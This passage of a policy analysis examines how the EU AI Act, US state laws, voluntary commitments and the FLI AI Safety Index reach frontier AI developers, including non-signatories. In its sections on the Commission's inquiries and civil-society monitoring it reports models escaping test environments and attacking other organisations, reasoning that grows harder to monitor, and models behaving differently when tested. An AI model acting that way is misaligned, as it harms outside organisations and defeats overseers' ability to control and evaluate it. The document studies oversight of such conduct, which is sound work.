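Suppose a Chinese laboratory publishes a model's weights, and a software company in Munich builds them into a product for hospitals. If the laboratory's terms don't mention Europe, the laboratory is the provider of the model and the Munich company is the provider only of the finished system. This holds even if the laboratory released the model only outside the EU, because the model counts as placed on the EU market when the system built on it arrives there, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. If the laboratory has clearly excluded the EU, the Munich company becomes the provider of the model as well.

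The company would then owe the Article 53 duties for a model that it did not train, and the Article 55 duties if the model poses systemic risk. It does not know what was in the training data, so it cannot write an honest summary, and it has probably never seen the results of the laboratory's safety tests. Because it would have trouble meeting these duties, a sensible company would choose another model.

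The rule therefore puts the burden on a firm that European authorities can easily find. It also lets the developer avoid the Act by adding a sentence to its licence, though it would then lose most of its European business customers. That loss is serious for a laboratory that depends on subscriptions and cloud contracts, but may matter little to one that gives its model away for prestige.

An exclusion in a licence doesn't stop anyone from downloading the file either. It would deter the Munich company's lawyers, but not a criminal in the same city. The Act reaches commercial use much better than it reaches copies, and controlling copies is a separate problem.

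### What a signature changes

Developers have the same legal duties whether or not they sign the Code of Practice, but signatories can point to their adherence to the Code to prove that they meet those duties. The European Commission says this brings less administrative work and more legal certainty than other methods. When the first signatures came in, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

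A developer that has not signed the EU's code of practice must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. xAI must do this for the two chapters it did not sign, and Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot must do it for every chapter. All four still owe the Article 53 duties and, for any model with systemic risk, the same testing and incident reporting as Anthropic. They may use their own methods, but the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, may find those methods inadequate.

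*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) argues that the Code asks even the providers that sign it to justify their criteria, but largely lets them decide what counts as an adequate justification. Two of its three examples come from OpenAI's report on its model GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This was the cautious choice, but it was a judgement, and another company could make the opposite one. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but still released the model.

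The biggest practical difference may be how the AI Office treats a developer day to day. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the Office's preferred first step, with formal powers available if talks are not enough. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and have been in such talks since 2025. A developer that stays out of them misses the chance to settle problems quietly, and the AI Office knows less about it when something goes wrong.

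The Office has other ways to learn about absent developers. It has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. If a Chinese developer refuses to document its model, its European customers can complain, which can lead the Office to ask questions.

### From a request to a fine

If talks fail, the AI Office can demand documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) allows it access to the model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking whether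 they have had contracts with the provider or its competitors in at least the previous twelve months.

This access is close to what Amodei asked companies to offer voluntarily when he proposed embedded evaluators. The Commission can demand it from Meta or DeepSeek, which have made no such promise to the EU. However, it gets access only for a particular evaluation, not permanently.

Article 93 allows the Commission to request corrective measures. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the availability of a model, withdraw it, or recall it. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding even if the provider declined to sign a voluntary code.

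Article 101 covers fines. The Commission opens proceedings, sends the provider its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if the provider appears at first sight to have broken the law. This urgent power could be the most useful one against a weakest-link danger, because a fine two years after an attack would not undo it.

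The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, that is three-quarters of a year's sales. For a company with a turnover of €300 billion, which is on the scale of Alphabet, Google's parent, the maximum is €9 billion, or about eleven days' sales. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it does not have to impose the maximum.

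A fine deters only if the Commission can collect it. Meta sells advertising across Europe and would have to pay. A Chinese laboratory that releases its model weights for free and has no European assets might not, and the Commission's best remaining threat would be to cut off its European customers and hosts. In the model of the ten developers, a penalty above 2.5 made restraint worthwhile, but for a developer that expects to pay only one time in five, the penalty would have to exceed 12.5.

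The AI Office is also small for the job. Only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the non-profit Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

Fines on American companies also have political consequences. When the Commission announced in 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission's decision to go ahead with that announcement makes its threat of fines credible, but each fine is likely to strain its relations with Washington.

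### The first requests

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and sent requests for information within the month. Accounts differ on when it sent them, who received them and whether the recipients had to answer.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the requests to 24 August. A law firm's article on the legal site Mondaq gives 29 August. But on 26 August, a Commission spokesman had already said that requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. His statement rules out 29 August and is consistent with 24 August. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology,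 wrote that weekend and that The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quotes.

The Commission has not named the recipients, so it is harder to establish who they are. The article on Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about safety and security. The other asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, because they had neither published a training summary nor joined the informal dialogues. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes the same two sets and reports Virkkunen's explanation that some providers did not receive the security questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. But TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as referring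 to more than 30 companies across both areas.

Mätzler's version may reconcile these accounts. He writes that providers of general-purpose models received a request, and that those whose models carry systemic risk received additional questions under Article 55. If so, "more than 30" is the total, and only some of those providers received the security questions. That would mean not all of these companies had stayed away from the dialogues.

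Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had sent requests for information to Chinese companies, among others, and was reviewing the replies. Since no major Chinese developer has signed the Code, this is the best evidence so far that the Act reaches developers that haven't signed. The evidence is modest, because a request takes the Commission little effort and nobody outside the Commission knows which Chinese companies answered or how fully.

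The last disagreement was over the word "simple". Regnier called the letters simple requests for information, and according to Mätzler that was also their title. Under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. The rules for models are stricter. In the Commission's text, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that fails to comply with an Article 91 request or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Virkkunen had said earlier in the year that answering such requests would become mandatory in August. If the letters relied on Article 91, as the Mondaq article assumes, the recipients had to reply, and "simple" meant only that the Commission was not yet accusing anyone.

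### OpenAI, Anthropic and models still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic, the first two companies the Commission publicly singled out, had both signed the whole Code. In October the Commission asked them about incidents that summer in which their models had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. It sent more questions on 6 November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In her view, the companies do not always know what their agents are doing.

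According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their safety and security practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited people familiar with the matter who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

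Those proceedings would test how far the Act applies inside a developer's own laboratory. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market, not models in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. But he said the Act would apply if a model escaped from the test and affected the EU market, as he said had happened with Hugging Face.

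This reading is strained. A model that breaks into somebody's server is not "available for distribution or use" in any ordinary sense, and it would be odd if a developer became a provider by accident. Bloomberg's sources suggest a better argument, that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic already have models on the European market and must assess their risks. They must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing another of the most advanced models, so some duties begin before release.

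That argument would not work against a developer with nothing on the European market. If such a company trained a dangerous model and kept it for internal use, the Commission would have to rely on the official's reading, and could do so only after the model had caused harm.

### Who falls under the American thresholds?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also bind developers that have signed nothing. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both target developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but impose the main duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeated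 violations in New York, both far below the AI Act's ceiling for even the smallest company. The comparison below also applies to Illinois's frontier measure, SB 315, wherever it uses the same thresholds.

An analysis of China's proposed export rules in the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2×10²⁵ FLOP. No released Chinese model was estimated to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 20 October 2026.

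| Rule | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Largest Chinese models, at about 2×10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose model | 10²³ | Covered, at 200 times the threshold |
| AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Covered, at twice the threshold |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 10²⁶, with main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Not covered, at a fifth of the threshold |

The American thresholds therefore exclude every Chinese developer, because all of them fall below the compute threshold. The $500 million revenue threshold would not exempt Alibaba, which earns many times that each year. But it could later exempt a smaller laboratory from the heaviest duties if the laboratory crossed the compute threshold before it had much income.

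Compute also understates what these models can do. Chinese laboratories are short of chips, and many use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the model is active at any moment. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which about 95 billion are active at a time, as its name indicates. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. If Alibaba had trained the model on 35 trillion tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be about 2×10²⁵ FLOP. With every parameter active, it would be about 5×10²⁶, five times the American threshold. The fully active model would probably be more capable, but a law that counts only operations will still understate the danger an efficient developer poses.

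A threshold based on parameter count would cover more of them. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. But developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they could stay just below any limit.

The EU's margin is also narrow. An outside estimate of 2×10²⁵ could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the developer's own records, which someone would have to check, might put the model just under the threshold. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarises, objects that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. Most Chinese models are smaller and may qualify for the exemption if they are open-source. If the Commission's review raised the threshold much above 2×10²⁵, even the largest Chinese models would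 no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, and the Commission would have to designate them one by one.

Whether the American thresholds are too high depends on the danger. If a new danger appears first in the most expensive models, which American companies train, a threshold of 10²⁶ covers the right models. But if attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards among those capable enough for their purpose, the threshold misses some of the models they are most likely to choose. Lowering it to 10²⁵ would bring the largest Chinese models within the laws' terms, but it would not give California a way to enforce its law against a company in Beijing.

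Federal law can also pre-empt, or displace, state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot itself displace a state statute. That takes an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. According to the Financial Times report that Uuk relays, the Democrats then won both chambers in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. A bill that only displaced the state laws would now probably be hard to pass, but one that replaced them with a national standard might have a better chance. Congress would then have to decide whether to keep a threshold that no Chinese developer has reached.

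## Do companies keep their voluntary commitments?

The American state laws let a developer decide most of what its safety framework contains. On other matters, such as guarding model weights or letting outsiders check their work, companies in the United States have mostly made voluntary promises. They have kept some of these, chiefly the ones that cost little or help sell the product, but nobody has yet shown that they kept them because they had signed.

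### What a promise can do without a penalty

A public commitment lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with what it promised. Without one, a critic who thinks a company tests its models too little can normally say only that it should test more. If the company has promised outside tests for biological and cyber risks, the critic can ask for the results.

A poor answer may damage the company's reputation, but only among people who notice and care. A bank choosing between two suppliers may care a good deal, while a student using a free chatbot probably won't. Vague wording also protects the company, because it is hard to show that it has broken a promise to "empower" a team.

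A broken promise can sometimes be grounds for legal action as well. American consumer law forbids deceptive statements, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A broken safety promise might support a similar case, but plaintiffs will prefer a statute where one exists. OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and the plaintiffs rely on a computer-fraud law and California's frontier AI act, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

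Voluntary commitments have had their clearest influence on legislators. Zhang and colleagues recount that Karnofsky, an early advocate of safety frameworks, argued that companies could try them voluntarily before governments turned them into regulation, as California and New York have since done. Because California now requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, a cautious developer has a reason to make its next version vaguer.

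Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a stricter test taken from the political theorist Bovens. Someone is accountable if others can see what they do and a competent body can make them justify it and impose consequences. Voluntary commitments usually provide a little visibility and neither of the other two conditions. Rost calls them the weakest institutional design of the six arrangements he compares, but includes them because they are what governs the most capable systems. His ratings are one analyst's judgement, but this one seems hard to dispute.

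### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, report their models' capabilities and limits, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

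These commitments were to last until regulation covered the same matters. They stayed in place after President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI. They covered less than the publicity suggested. The July text applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, so read literally, it placed no obligations on a company launching a model as good as GPT-4. In September the White House changed the threshold to each company's own best model.

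Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 indicators taken word for word from the eight commitments. A company got one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. They ignored leaks, press reports and anything published after 31 December 2024.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363 (75.6%). Two people scoring by coin toss would agree on about half, so the scores depend a good deal on judgement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. The whole team discussed the disputed cases before settling the scores.

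The average company scored 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had had only about five months since signing. The companies did much better on some indicators than on others:

| What the companies promised | Companies with sufficient public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
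| Report what people should not use it for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Red-team for every kind of risk listed | 2 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Describing what a model can do helps a company sell it, so the top row would probably look the same without the commitments. The commitments near the bottom attract few customers. According to Wang and colleagues, MIT Technology Review had found a similar pattern a year after the first companies signed. It asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and the six that replied could show more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information or rewarding outside reports.

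Companies scored worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but the average can't exceed 20.8% with eleven zeros and no company above two-thirds.) Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft scored highest, with two of the three points each. Only Anthropic mentioned a programme against insider threats.

### What a zero means

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate document. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without disclosing it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of compliance.

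Secrecy is most defensible for weight security, because a detailed description of a company's defenses would help a thief. Some of the eleven also had little to guard. The commitment covers only proprietary and unreleased weights, several signatories mainly build products on other companies' models, and Meta was publishing the weights of its main models. The 17% therefore reflects what companies disclose more than how easily someone could steal a model. Even so, each of the three points went to at least one company, so companies can disclose something useful without compromising their security.

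For bounties, however, a score of zero comes close to showing that a company did not keep its promise, although the researchers may have missed some announcements. The companies promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, and a bounty is useless if nobody has heard of it. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 34.4%.

Some scores are too generous. The average for watermarking and related methods was 92.2%, partly because companies that don't generate audio or images automatically received full scores. The eight companies that do generate them averaged 83.9%. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child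 sexual exploitation.

Public documents also contain little information about what happens when safety conflicts with a deadline. One of the five points OpenAI missed was for empowering trust and safety teams. According to Duball, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that staff concerns about the security of OpenAI's models had gone unheeded months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing. The two findings are almost two years apart and do not prove a continuous failing. But OpenAI, which had the best record of disclosure, still had a serious problem of the kind its promises were supposed to prevent.

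### The Seoul commitments

The commitments that companies made at Seoul in May 2024 are more exact, because readers can check whether a company has published a framework. The signatories, now twenty, promised to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development and to publish a framework setting out the thresholds beyond which they would not tolerate a risk. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below their own threshold.

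According to Zhang and colleagues, eight of the twenty signatories had published no framework, including all three Chinese signatories they name (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). The other twelve had published one, which matches their count of all companies worldwide with a published framework in December 2025. Frameworks published since then are weaker evidence of good faith, because the companies may simply be obeying California's law.

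Publishing a framework is also the easiest part of the commitment to keep. Oxford researchers cited by Zhang and colleagues compared the published frameworks and found that they increasingly share an outline but often differ in how specific they are. Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has argued that developers have a strong incentive to comply only superficially because stopping work on a model is so expensive.

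Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause shows how weakly the hardest part of the Seoul promise binds companies. Anthropic could argue that it didn't break the promise, since each signatory sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. A policy director at METR, the evaluation group that had helped Anthropic write the original policy, feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually without ever triggering an alarm. No government or fellow signatory had the power to make Anthropic justify the change. In the company's favour, it made the change openly, and its choice to rewrite the pledge rather than ignore it suggests that it took the pledge seriously.

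### The White House accord of 2026

The press uses two names for the accord that six companies signed in September. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* explains that the document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump posted it online as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Hindustan Times joins the two into one long title. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence, not machines cleverer than people. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence".

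The text fills about a page. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four points at length. Each company is to:

- run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and that stop them from hacking into other systems
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to see that someone fixes any problems
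- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to make the same check
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports of both and see that the company acts on them

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards, and they accept that it may make sense to write these steps into law over time.

The accord is better designed than the 2023 text in one way, because it makes particular people responsible for checking whether the company keeps its word. But the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If the company sets its alarm to go off only in extreme cases, and the alarm does so, the auditor can truthfully report that it works as intended. The accord creates no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two clean audits may mean quite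 different things.

The auditors' reports go to the company's board, and the published text doesn't promise to show them to anyone else. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* Under these terms, a repeat of the study by Wang and colleagues might again find very little evidence of compliance, even if all six companies did everything they had promised.

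The accord states no penalty for companies that ignore it. Trump called the accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks said that existing laws would punish companies that neglect security. Safety advocates replied that such laws apply only after the damage is done. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's four points do not include the limits on speed that Amodei had asked for earlier that month.

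The administration set up a task force to deal with the companies. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC would lead it. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported later that month that it had adopted its charter. The FTC chairman's role may matter more than anything in the accord because his agency has power over deceptive statements, but it is hard to accuse a company of deception when it has promised so little in detail.

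CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports, citing a White House statement, that members of the task force met the signatories on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor, and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The statement names SpaceX where the accord named xAI, and both are Elon Musk's companies.

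These dates let outsiders tell whether a company is late, which they could not do with the 2023 commitments. But the dates are in an awkward order. The auditors arrive a month before companies must have standards for them to audit against, and the board committees may meet to review compliance on the day those standards are due. A committee that met that day could review little except whether the company had hired people.

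### Does signing change behaviour?

A company that signs a voluntary commitment and then behaves well may have improved because of the promise, or it may have signed because it already behaved well and had nothing to lose. In the first case, governments should collect more signatures. In the second, signing doesn't make the world safer, though it may still help customers identify careful companies.

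Estimating the effect of signing a voluntary commitment requires scores from before and after, both for companies that signed and for comparable ones that did not. Suppose a group of companies meets 60% of a checklist before signing and 70% two years later, while comparable companies that never sign go from 30% to 40%. Both groups gained ten percentage points, so signing seems to have had no effect, even though the signatories score much higher. If the signatories had reached 80% instead, their extra ten-point gain would be a first estimate of the effect.

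Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only after they had made their commitments. Their automated search also covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so some companies may have earned points for things they did before committing to anything.

Their figures still contain some hints, most of which point to selection. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, and the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Six of the seven July signatories were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, and they took the top six places. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average. Signing early had no visible effect on Inflection's score, so the July group's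 lead probably reflects what kind of companies the other six were.

The Seoul record is more ambiguous. If the two counts of twelve describe the same companies, then 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025 and no company outside the list had. That is what one would expect if signing leads companies to publish. But Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, so the summit can't have prompted that one. Among Chinese developers, signing made no visible difference. None of the three signatories had published a framework, and on the same reading of the counts, neither had DeepSeek or Alibaba, which had not signed.

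Comparing companies that signed a commitment with those that didn't can also underestimate its effect. When a legislature turns the promise into law, companies that never signed have to follow it too, so the gap between the two groups closes even though the promise mattered a great deal.

The accord's deadlines offer a cleaner test than either earlier set of commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to let in outside evaluators before they signed it, so if they hire auditors, that will show little about the accord's effect. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had made no such promise in that exchange, and Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, are a reasonable comparison group for them. If those four signatories hire auditors by the end of December and Microsoft and Amazon do not, that would be some evidence that signing affected what companies did. If all six hire them, the accord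 probably added little to the pressure that every large developer already faced after that summer's attacks.

Six companies is a small sample, and Microsoft and Amazon may have had their own reasons for not signing. The test also requires knowing which companies already had an auditor in September. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publicly report, six months after making a commitment, what they did about each point and whether they would have done it anyway. For the accord, those reports would be due at the end of March 2027, but the signatories have not promised to write them.

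## What can civil-society monitors learn about non-signatories?

A developer that has signed no agreement has not promised to report on itself, but civil-society monitors can study it without its consent. They can read what it publishes, test the models it sells or gives away, track the construction of its data centres, and publish what its employees tell them. Monitors can do this for Meta or DeepSeek regardless of which agreements either company has joined, although they learn much more about what a developer releases than about what it does in private.

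### What outsiders can see

Reading public documents is the cheapest method. Technical reports, safety frameworks and terms of use show what a company claims to do, and comparing old and new versions shows what it has dropped. They don't show whether the claims are true. A missing document is as hard to interpret as a zero in the study by Wang and colleagues, and gaps are common. AI News reports that almost every frontier developer publishes capability test results, but that most entries in the safety and responsible-AI benchmark table of Stanford's 2026 AI Index are empty.

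A monitor can fill some of these gaps by testing the model. If the weights are public, it can download a copy and run the tests on its own machines, where the developer can't refuse, watch or interfere. It can also train the safeguards out of its copy to find out what capabilities a determined attacker could get from the model. Someone testing a closed model has to buy access, and the developer can close the account, add a filter or change the model during the tests. In this respect, outsiders can learn more about DeepSeek's models than about OpenAI's. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that openness can support transparency but makes it harder to control how people modify and use a model.

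Tests have their own limits. A failed attempt to get dangerous help from a model may only mean that the tester wasn't skilled enough. Some models can now tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Outsiders can't test an open-weight model until its weights are released, which is too late to influence the decision to release it.

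Data centres are harder to hide than documents. Satellite photographs, planning applications and power contracts show how large a site is, and an analyst can estimate from its power supply how many chips it could run. The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates of this kind. They are a useful check on a secretive developer, which can't train a record-breaking model without enough chips. But a photograph doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or running existing ones for customers, and a developer that rents its computing power may have no data centre of its own to photograph.

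Outsiders depend mostly on leaks to learn what goes on inside a company. Employees take documents to journalists, and occasionally someone extracts information from the model itself. In 2025 Richard Weiss extracted a document of about 14,000 tokens from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, describing the character the company wanted the model to have. Anthropic confirmed that the document was genuine and had been used in training. Leaks depend on luck, however, and a laboratory whose staff seldom talk to journalists may look better than it is.

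Monitors need a company's consent for regular access to its training runs and internal use of its models. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, but developers that have made no such promise are not obliged to do the same.

Government evaluators, who are not part of civil society, often get such access. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, had tested more than 30 advanced models by the time of its first public trends report. Until then, it had shared its results mainly within government and with the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Independent monitors usually see less but can publish everything they see.

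### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest attempt to grade developers on this kind of evidence. Its fourth edition, published in July, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

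The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, the press and safety benchmarks run by other groups. They also sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. xAI did not, for the first time since the Index began. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, weighting each indicator as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

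| Company | Score (A = 4.0) | Grade | Signed EU Code | Signed at Seoul | Published a safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D− | No | No | No | No |
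| xAI | 0.65 | F | One chapter | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Small differences in this table mean little. The letter grades appear to be rounded down, so OpenAI's 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, although one passage of the Index gives it that grade. If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a full letter more, its domain average would rise by 0.25 and its overall score by about 0.04, enough for a C+. No single reviewer could close the gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

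The Index is more informative about some developers than others. xAI's framework has thresholds, but reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. They found little to assess for DeepSeek and Mistral, so those companies' failing grades in risk assessment largely reflect a lack of evidence. The best grade any company received for existential safety was D+, and none had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm.

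The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. The changes at Anthropic and OpenAI were already well known. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. All four companies had signed at Seoul and remained on the list, so someone who looked only at signatures would have seen no change. This is one of the Index's firmer findings, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

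The Index revealed much less about what happened inside the companies. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in the same summer that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Evidence collection had ended before the attack, but later evidence of the same kind might not have helped. The reviewers noticed that outsiders had finished testing OpenAI's model only after a period of broad internal use, and the Index recommended that the company assess the risks of internal use earlier. The reviewers could tell that independent checks on internal use came too late, but not what was happening during that use.

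### Do signatories get better grades?

Whether a company signed is a poor guide to that individual company's grade. Mistral signed both the EU Code and the Seoul commitments but ranked last, while Meta refused to sign the Code and ranked fourth. Alibaba signed neither, yet it ranked above xAI, which signed at Seoul and accepted one chapter of the Code.

On average, though, signatories of the Code score higher. The four companies that signed all of it have a mean score of 1.82, compared with 0.89 for the four that signed none of it. Without Mistral, the signatories' mean would be 2.32, so a single company changes the gap from about 0.9 to 1.4. Chance could also explain some of the pattern. If signing had nothing to do with scores, the three best of those eight companies would still all be signatories about one time in fourteen.

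A bigger difficulty is that the signatories differ from the other companies in many ways. The top three are, or belong to, rich American companies that keep the weights of their best models closed and employ large safety teams. Three of the four that signed no part of the Code are Chinese. Wealth, nationality or closed weights could each explain most of the gap even if the Code had no effect, and nine companies are too few to separate these explanations.

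The Index also counts signatures directly, so part of the link between signing and grades comes from its scoring method. Two of its ten indicators for information sharing record whether a company signed the Code and the Seoul commitments, and some companies without a framework got a slightly higher grade for frameworks because they had signed such commitments.

Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta's grade rose from D to D+ and xAI's fell from D to F. Neither company joined or left the Code or the Seoul commitments in that time, so changes in signatory status can't explain the new grades.

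### Monitors with other methods

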